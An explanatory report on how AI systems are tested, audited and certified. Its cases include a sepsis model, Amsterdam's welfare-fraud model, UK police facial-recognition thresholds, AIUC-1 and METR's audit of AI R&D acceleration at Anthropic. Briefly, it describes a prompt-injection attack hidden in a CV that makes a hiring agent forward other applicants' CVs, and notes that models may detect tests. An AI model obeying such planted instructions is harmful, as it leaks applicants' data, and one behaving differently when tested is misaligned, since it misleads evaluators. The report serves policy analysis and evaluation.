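Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to use data that takes account of the setting where they intend the system to be used. A requirement like that might have prompted more testing, but a provider can't test in every hospital. Each hospital could instead run the model on its own past records before switching on the alerts. It would need about 340 sepsis cases to estimate the share the model catches to within about five percentage points. At Michigan's rates, that would require records from about 5,100 stays, or roughly six weeks. The check would mainly take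 staff time, to extract the data and agree which patients had sepsis.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took far more precautions than Rotterdam or France's social security agency when developing Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French agency had never audited its model for bias.

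Amsterdam trained Smart Check on historical data and gave it 15 pieces of information about each application. The Digital Speaker's newsletter article *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the city chose a model whose decisions people can explain, left out sensitive characteristics and consulted stakeholders. The first version still flagged migrants and men more often than was fair. The city corrected this by reweighting the training data so that some examples counted more than others.

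The corrected model did well in testing. The city reported in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth, and that it was better than a member of staff at judging which applications were worth investigating.

The city then tried Smart Check on live applications and found that it was still neither fair nor effective, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained, including one against women, and that the city dropped the project. The Digital Speaker adds that the model was now unfairly targeting Dutch nationals as well as women, the reverse of the original pattern.

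It isn't clear why the correction failed, but a change in the mix of applicants can be enough. Suppose a corrected model wrongly flags 20% of honest men and 20% of honest women in the old data. Among the women, it flags 10% of those with a steady income and 40% of those with an irregular one, who make up a third of the group. If two-thirds of the women who apply during the pilot have irregular incomes, the model will wrongly flag 30% of honest women, although nobody has changed it:

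1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 40% = 30%

Historical data can also be incomplete. A city usually knows whether an application was sound only if somebody investigated it. If caseworkers rarely investigated applications from a certain group, the data will contain little evidence of how often the model would be wrong about that group.

In this case the city caught the failure because it ran a pilot and had said beforehand that it would use the results to decide whether the new way of working was better. CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 mentions testing in real-world conditions only in a note, as one way to check that safeguards work. If the drafters required this testing for systems like this one, more providers would find such problems before a full launch.

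A live pilot is more expensive than a laboratory test, and it also burdens applicants, who may be investigated because of a model that the city later abandons. The city could instead run the model without showing caseworkers its results. But to learn whether the model was right, the city would still have to investigate some of the flagged applications and a random sample of the others.

### The match threshold in police facial recognition

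UK police can use facial recognition software to compare a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the closest candidates above a chosen match threshold. With a lower threshold, police miss fewer true matches but get more false ones.

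The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested this Cognitec software for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The test, which the government published in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies*, followed two parts of ISO/IEC 19795, the standard for biometric testing. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

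With no threshold, the correct person was the top match in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, every search for someone who isn't in the database also returns candidates, all of them wrong. The next table shows, at different thresholds, how often the software found the right person and how often it returned at least one false match when the person wasn't in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match: everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
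|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches with photographs of Black women produced false matches about 100 times as often as searches with photographs of white women. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women was close to zero, but the gap was far too large to be due to chance. The rate for Asian people of both sexes was 4.0%.

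Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but created a different gap between racial groups. The software then found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

A false match mainly affects the person the software wrongly suggests from the database, who could become a suspect. Most of the people the software suggested belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the mix of people police search for can therefore affect who appears in the results even more than bias in the algorithm does.

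The standard covers how to run and report such a test but doesn't set the threshold that police must use. Depending on the threshold, the same software could produce almost no false matches or a great many, and the laboratory would have followed the standard in both cases.

Police also use the software under harder conditions. The volunteers' photographs were generally of good quality, while images from security cameras may be dark or blurred. The police database is also about 105 times as large as the laboratory's, so a search has many more chances to find a lookalike. If each photograph had the same independent chance of causing a false match, a rate of 0.2% in the laboratory's database would become about 19% in the police one:

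1 − (1 − 0.002)<sup>105</sup> ≈ 19%

This is only a rough guide, because false matches aren't independent and the two databases contain different people. But it suggests a threshold that looks safe in the laboratory may be too low for police use.

### What police and the Home Office did next

*Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026), states that the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September and raised the threshold, which greatly reduced it. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting too few leads, according to internal documents reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey). Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

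At around 25,000 searches a month, that would be 10,500 fewer searches with a result. The laboratory's figures suggest a much smaller loss of true matches, since the system found the right person 92% of the time even at a threshold of 0.90. Perhaps most of the lost results were false matches, and police lost little of value. Or perhaps true matches from poor-quality images score much lower than those from the laboratory's good photographs. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but investigators could have found out by following up a random sample of the lost results.

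The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. Judging by the laboratory's results, that would mean a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, was not told until late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

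The Home Office's main defence is that officers check every result. A trained user and an investigator must both look at a potential match, treat it as intelligence rather than evidence, and look for evidence elsewhere before acting. Police reissued their guidance after the tests, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the software.

The inspectors published their findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of stored images, in November 2026. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred images or images containing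 several faces. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard in practice than in the guidance.

UK police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to software vendor CaraComp's account of the inspection, *Facial recognition technology* (2026). If the 74% is comparable with the earlier figures, police have not gone back to the threshold that produced matches in 14% of searches.

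The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over a range of thresholds, the algorithm found the right person every time and made no false matches in any group. This is much better than Cognitec's result, but the laboratory used a similar method and set of images, so the same doubts remain about poor-quality photographs and a database of 19 million. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests, the Home Office promises to monitor accuracy and fairness in use.

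Forces will be able to adopt the new algorithm from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The government also plans a law requiring independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. But the Home Office does not issue guidance on thresholds. As Jones explained in March 2026, a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces and has to balance fairness against finding true matches.

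A stricter requirement could make police test the software at the threshold they use, on images like theirs, and set a maximum difference between groups. On the laboratory's images, meeting it need not lead to many more missed matches. If the threshold were raised from 0.80 to 0.85, the software would miss 16 more people in every 1,000 searches for someone in the database, and would avoid false matches in 25 of every 1,000 searches for someone who isn't. The increase in missed matches could be far larger on real police images, so it should be measured on them.

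### When the system changes

The police software has also changed since its introduction. The Home Office updated the algorithm in 2021, and its tests found that the system then returned seven times as many correct matches, but that false matches were more common for women than for men. Wilding and Boffey report that earlier versions had similar problems with bias, so the update may not have caused this one. But anyone who looked only at correct matches would have seen an improvement and missed the bias.

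Leaving a system unchanged has risks too. The police were still using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec says the upgrades significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The National Physical Laboratory's results can't confirm this, since they apply only to the version the laboratory tested.

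Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Adapting the CV tool to decide which employees to promote would probably count, but correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would not. Retraining the model on new CVs is harder to classify, because the provider may not know whether the change affects compliance until it has tested the new version.

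CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to review both planned and unintended changes, and to validate the system again even after modifications that aren't substantial. It also lets providers plan changes in advance, which is particularly useful for systems that keep learning. A provider that wants to rely on this can document:

- what will change, and how it expects performance to change
- how to identify each version
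- the procedure for making the change, with test data, methods and limits
- the risks, including the combined effect of all the planned changes

The combined effect of several small updates is easy to overlook. Suppose the CV tool misses 3% of suitable applicants, and the company sets a limit of 5% but approves any update that adds no more than half a percentage point to the previous version's rate. Five updates could each pass and together raise the rate to 5.5%. The company should therefore compare each version with the original limit as well as with the previous version.

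In the United States, the FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. In its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for a plan that describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and keeps the device within its intended use.

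The FDA's plans are similar in content to the European draft, but the FDA reviews a plan before the company can rely on it. A European provider that assesses its own system can approve its own plan, including the test limits. An outside review would make it harder to choose lax limits, but the provider would have to pay for it and wait for the result.

Testing every update also costs money. If the maker of the CV tool wants two recruiters to each label the same 1,000 new CVs for every update, and each recruiter needs three minutes per CV, the labelling will take 100 hours per update. The company could save money by reusing the same CVs, but its engineers would gradually learn which changes improve the score on that set.

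### Would monitoring catch these failures?

Supporters of the European approach can reply that no test before sale will find every problem, which is why providers have to keep monitoring their systems. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires this monitoring to be "active and systematic" and to track whether the provider's safeguards work.

Monitoring can work well for the sepsis model because a hospital usually finds out within days whether a patient had sepsis, so it can compare the alerts with what happened. But hundreds of American hospitals were already using the model when Wong and colleagues published their results. A duty to monitor would have helped only if Epic or the hospitals had made that comparison and acted on it sooner.

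With the CV tool, the employer never finds out how good the rejected applicants were, and it can't learn this from complaints. If the original version screens 2,000 applicants a month and misses 110 suitable ones, and 1% of those 110 complain, the employer will receive about one complaint a month. It could instead interview a random 300 of the people the tool rejected, and would expect to find about 18 suitable ones. At an hour each, the interviews would take one person eight weeks. That is a lot of staff time for a small employer, but several customers could share the work if the provider organised it.

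Monitoring can also repeat the mistake in the original test. A provider that keeps checking whether the tool agrees with recruiters could report steady performance for years without learning whether the recruiters are right.

In the police case, the tests revealed the bias while the software was in use, and police kept using it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, but this is reassuring only if they would have noticed and recorded such arrests. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says police are not logging their use of the technology, so people could become suspects without realising why.

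Amsterdam also found bias in use, but it stopped using its system, Smart Check. Stopping was easier for the city because Smart Check was still a pilot and caseworkers could go on screening applications as before. The police had come to depend on their software for leads, and lost most of those leads when they raised the threshold.

A provider or deployer could make stopping easier by deciding before launch what result would lead it to restrict or withdraw the system. The rule on defining breaches of quality objectives in CEN-CENELEC's draft partly covers this. If police chiefs had published a maximum acceptable gap in false matches between groups, they could still have lowered the threshold again in 2024, but they would have had to admit breaking their own limit.

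## Can general-purpose models and AI agents be certified?

The CV tool, the sepsis model and the police software each have one job, so an assessor can at least ask how well they do it. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a contract, write software or advise someone about a rash. An AI agent uses such a model to take actions, such as sending emails or running code. Certifiers can assess an agent set up for a particular job, but they have no agreed way to certify that the underlying model is safe for everything people might do with it.

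### Why these systems are hard to assess

Suppose the maker of the CV tool replaces it with a hiring agent. The maker rents a general-purpose model from a large developer, writes a prompt with instructions for the model, and connects it to the employer's email and calendar. The agent reads CVs, writes to applicants and books interviews.

The maker of this agent can state a narrow intended purpose and validate the agent for it. The model's developer can't easily do the same, because the model's intended purpose may be as broad as helping people with their work, and no set of test questions represents all of that work.

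The agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and its prompt. If employers can switch ten tools on or off, there are 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) combinations. To show an error rate below 5% for each one, a laboratory would need at least 59 cases per combination, or about 60,000 cases. It would have to start again if somebody rewrote the prompt. In practice, it would test only the most common or dangerous combinations.

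A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If filling a vacancy takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get all 20 right only about 82% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and the agent never corrects itself.

Some users will also try to make the agent fail. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to forward everyone else's CVs. If a laboratory tries 3,000 such attacks and none works, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar attacks would succeed. But if 0.1% did succeed, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a new type of attack might work every time.

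Developers often change their models and the surrounding software. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. A certificate for the hiring agent could name the model version, the prompt and the tools, and lapse if any of them changed. This would keep the certificate accurate, but the maker might need a new one every month.

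Models may also detect that they are being tested. In a 2026 review of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, raised the concern that this could weaken tests of the model's behaviour, according to PulseAugur.

### The European code of practice

The AI Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, which would carry the same presumption of conformity as those on high-risk systems. But as of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament research briefing *AI Act*. The Commission instead refers developers to its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and, as the Commission acknowledges, carries no presumption of conformity.

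Fortune (2026) reports that under the code, developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" (large-scale harm from the most capable models) must give external evaluators free access to test those models. Access doesn't determine what the evaluators should measure or what result is good enough. Two evaluators could use different tasks to test how well the same model carries out cyberattacks and reach opposite conclusions.

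The code also requires developers to assign responsibility inside the company for overseeing these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance. Developers must give the people they assign enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities, because this part of the commitment most needs clarifying. An auditor could use the checklist to confirm that somebody is responsible for assurance, but would learn little from it about how the model behaves.

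Providers can assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act. Fortune reports that some people read the code and the Act together as implying a need for independent auditors, but that reading goes too far for these uses.

### AIUC-1

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a developer manages its work, and an AILuminate grade covers what a chatbot writes in reply to hazardous prompts. Neither covers what an agent does with access to a company's email. AIUC-1 is a certification scheme designed for agents. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up rather than a recognised standards body, wrote it.

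The scheme has 50 requirements, and AIUC modelled it on the security scheme SOC 2 and on Moody's credit ratings, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The requirements cover data privacy, security, safety, reliability and risks to society. The scheme combines adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, with an audit of the developer's controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. BSI is one of the firms that carry out the audit.

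| Part of the scheme | Who is responsible | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of controls | An accredited auditor that the developer chooses | The developer has the policies, processes and controls that AIUC-1 requires |
| Technical testing | AIUC | How the agent responded to a set of attacks and difficult requests |
| Certificate | AIUC | The agent and its developer met the requirements within the stated scope |
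| Insurance | AIUC, with traditional insurers | Somebody will pay for certain losses if the agent causes them |

The combination suits agents better than a management certificate alone because it includes testing of the product. But the results apply only to the version and set-up that AIUC tested, and the developer has some discretion over which tools, data flows and uses are in scope. An employer buying the hiring agent should check that the tests covered its email connection and that AIUC has repeated them since the model last changed.

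Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the scheme is tied to insurance. AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, argues that insurers have often made products safer. He told Fortune (2025) that car insurers built crash-test standards, and that "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." Suppose an insurer charges $40,000 a year for a policy that pays $1 million after a serious data leak. If the agent has a 2% chance of causing one each year, the insurer expects to pay out $20,000 and makes money. If the chance is 6%, it expects to pay out $60,000 and loses money, so it has good reason to find out how risky the agent is.

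Insurers have a financial incentive to look for problems only when their policies cover the resulting losses. AIUC issued its first policy for an AI agent to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). If the hiring agent unfairly rejected someone who never complained, a policy like this would probably pay nothing, and the insurer would have no financial reason to look for such rejections.

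AIUC's other interests conflict. It writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Strict tests reduce the claims it has to pay but also bring in fewer customers. AIUC has less reason to be strict if the traditional insurers behind its policies bear most of the losses. The developer also chooses its auditor, so auditors who want repeat business face the same temptation as those in Gujarat. Moody's is not a reassuring model, because the borrowers it rates pay its fees, and it gave its top rating to many mortgage securities that it had to downgrade in the 2008 financial crisis.

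These conflicts don't show that AIUC's tests are weak. Published claims data would help determine whether they are, especially if AIUC compared certified agents with similar uncertified ones, but a scheme this new can't have much of it.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a different approach for the companies that build the most advanced models. Independent auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, because a model can cause harm before it goes on sale. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 with this proposal.

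The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | How the auditors work | What a finding can establish | Can auditors do it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited testing with restricted access, relying heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system, if the company's information is correct | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
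| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller examination of systems, processes and risks | Conclusions that depend much less on trusting the company | No |
| AAL-4 | The deepest verification | The company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | No |

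The Decoder reports that AVERI calls the assurance at the top level "treaty-grade", presumably because rival countries could rely on it.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how favorable its findings are, so they shouldn't be read as safety grades. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company is dangerously careless, and an AAL-1 audit could give a safer company a clean report. If a company advertised only "AAL-2", customers would know how thorough the audit was, but they would still need the auditor's conclusions to learn what it found.

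The auditors would check the company's claims, then compare its practices with its own safety policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. Where there is little regulation and best practice is unsettled, they would have to rely mainly on the company's own policy. The draft of EN 18286 has the same weakness, because it lets providers choose their own limits. However, Brundage and colleagues do want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria.

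AIUC helps to fund AVERI, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper with people from METR and other organisations that might carry out the audits. They may well be right that outsiders should check AI companies, but some of them would benefit if governments agreed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment at Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn with unusually deep access. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research there. If a company's models help build their successors, the models may improve faster than outsiders can assess the risks.

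Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

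METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to METR's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the team also saw forecasts for a future model. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

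METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for information. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

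Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results.

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
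| The same analysis with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The benchmark estimates use an index that combines scores from many tests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR suggests that the figure is lower with other developers included either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, though it presents both only as possibilities.

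METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the most important part of the reasoning. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

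Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's reason is plausible and not purely commercial, since publishing ways to make faster progress could increase the risk. But Anthropic also has an interest in what the public believes about its models, and outsiders can't tell whether it removed only what it had to.

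### METR's criticism of the August risk report

METR's access also let it compare two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

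In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had raised the more basic objection that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with weaknesses in its sample size and framing.

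The dispute over the August report resembles the one about the CV tool that missed 3% of applicants when the limit was 5%. A figure of 1.97 is below 2, but the uncertainty is many times larger than the gap of 0.03. For a threshold meant as an early warning, it would make sense to use a guard band and act at perhaps 1.5, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. The figure also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with a 19-month period that may have been unusually slow, so METR's figure of two is not necessarily equivalent to the policy's.

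Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

### Expert judgement and conformity

METR started with a question, whereas a conformity assessor starts with a list of requirements. METR could follow up whatever looked important, weigh conflicting evidence and answer with a range. A second team at Anthropic might have made other reasonable assumptions and arrived at 1.4 instead of 2, and METR's own team was not unanimous. An assessor applying a standard has less freedom, but a second assessor should reach the same verdict, and a buyer can look up what that verdict means.

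That freedom is useful when nobody yet knows what the requirements should be. An auditor checking whether Anthropic had published a risk report on time could have recorded a pass without noticing that the public version was worded more confidently than the private one.

In September, six weeks before METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was too early to talk of auditing AI companies. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on a safety benchmark may only mean that the developer trained the model to do well on it. Most of the companies' safety claims are also too vague to verify. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then try the same safety methods, independent scientists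 could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe from loss of control, because a certifier would have no reliable standard to certify against. It is a weaker argument against auditing in general, because the claim "Not yet by a factor of 2" was specific enough for METR to check, and the check was useful. But METR's assessment also shows how hard Cotra's alternative is to achieve, because the company that held the evidence decided how much the public could see.

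### Should evaluators need a licence?

AI companies currently largely choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms, which can vary a great deal even within one company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced a new approach that gives a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

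Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and says they should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These commitments are sensible, but the company being assessed still decides which evaluators are expert and independent enough.

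Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR depends on AI companies for the information it needs to do this kind of work, and it acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Brundage and colleagues would transfer some of this control to an outside body. They propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiers and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. They also want standard contracts with auditors, so that companies can't choose a lenient one, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. Accreditation would become a licence if the law required companies to use only accredited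 auditors.

Cotra's objection applies here too. An examiner can test whether accountants know the accounting rules, but there are no equivalent rules for judging whether an AI model might deceive its developer. A demanding licence could lock in today's weak methods and exclude researchers with better ones. It could also leave too few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues already consider it urgent to train more without lowering quality. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

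A government could regulate conflicts of interest without waiting for better science. It could require evaluators to disclose their fees, shareholdings and job offers, and prevent companies from vetoing unfavourable reports. It could add tests of competence later, as methods improve.

A licensing body could also help with redactions if it had the right to read the passages withheld from the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report, thinks Congress should ask for the complete version and subpoena Anthropic if necessary. A regulator with the full report could check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

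## What can developers, buyers and the people affected rely on?

A finding of conformity gives developers a modest legal advantage, though they hope it will protect them in court. It gives buyers some of the evidence they want that a product works. People harmed by the product want somebody to answer for it, but conformity gives them very little unless another law provides a remedy.

### Developers and product liability

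Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. *Directive 2024/2853* extends this law to software, including AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, the needs of its intended users and the relevant safety requirements. Conformity with those requirements counts in the manufacturer's favour but isn't decisive.

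If an injured person shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that the product is defective. The manufacturer then has to prove otherwise.

Suppose an AI fall detector misses an elderly man's fall, and he lies injured all night. If the detector conforms to every standard, he normally has to prove that it was defective. He could still win, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. If the detector doesn't keep logs that the law requires, the court will presume a defect. The AI Act's logging rules won't apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028, so until then the presumption would have to rest on a breach of some other safety law.

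A product liability claim depends on whether the product was safe enough, so the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard doesn't decide it. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that legal requirements caused the defect. But following a standard is voluntary, so this defence would be hard to use when the defect comes from a weakness in the standard, especially if the standard let the manufacturer choose its own test limit.

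Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If researchers had already shown that fall detectors often miss people who slide slowly off a chair, the manufacturer could not safely rely on a standard that left out such falls.

A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product left its control. This defence doesn't apply if the defect came from the manufacturer's own software update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A certificate for the version that a laboratory tested two years earlier would then be little help to the manufacturer.

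The documents that standards require can also help the claimant. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The injured man's lawyer could then learn that the test plan allowed the detector to miss one fall in five, and ask why. A manufacturer with good reasons for that limit would benefit from having written them down.

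The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or financial loss on its own, so if the CV tool wrongly rejects an applicant, they can't claim under it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that an AI provider or user was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

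### What buyers should ask

An employer that buys the CV tool can't claim under the directive either, because only individuals can. If the tool overlooks good candidates, the employer has to rely on its contract with the provider.

The employer also remains responsible for how it hires. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). From October 2027, an employer in Connecticut won't be able to defend against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool, but courts may consider evidence that it tested for bias. A good test report could therefore be more useful to the employer in court than a certificate for the provider's management system.

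In the EU, an employer that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties. It should know this before asking its software team to adapt the system.

A buyer could ask the provider these questions before signing:

| Question | What a good answer would include |
|---|---|
| What did the test count as a correct decision? | Evidence about how well people later did the job, not only recruiters' opinions |
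| Whose CVs did the laboratory use? | CVs from people applying for similar jobs |
| What was the pass mark, and who chose it? | A limit set before the test, with a reason |
| What cut-off score did the test use? | The cut-off that this employer will use |
| How many suitable applicants did the tool miss? | Numbers for each group, and the number of applicants whose group is unknown |
| Which version did the laboratory test? | The version on sale, or a list of the changes since |
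| What happens if the tool does worse here? | A right to have it corrected, and to leave the contract if that fails |

Cunningham and Witt advise employers to write several of these points into the contract, including notice of changes and help with audits. The contract could also guarantee a result, for example that the tool will find at least 80% of suitable applicants in a sample of the employer's own CVs.

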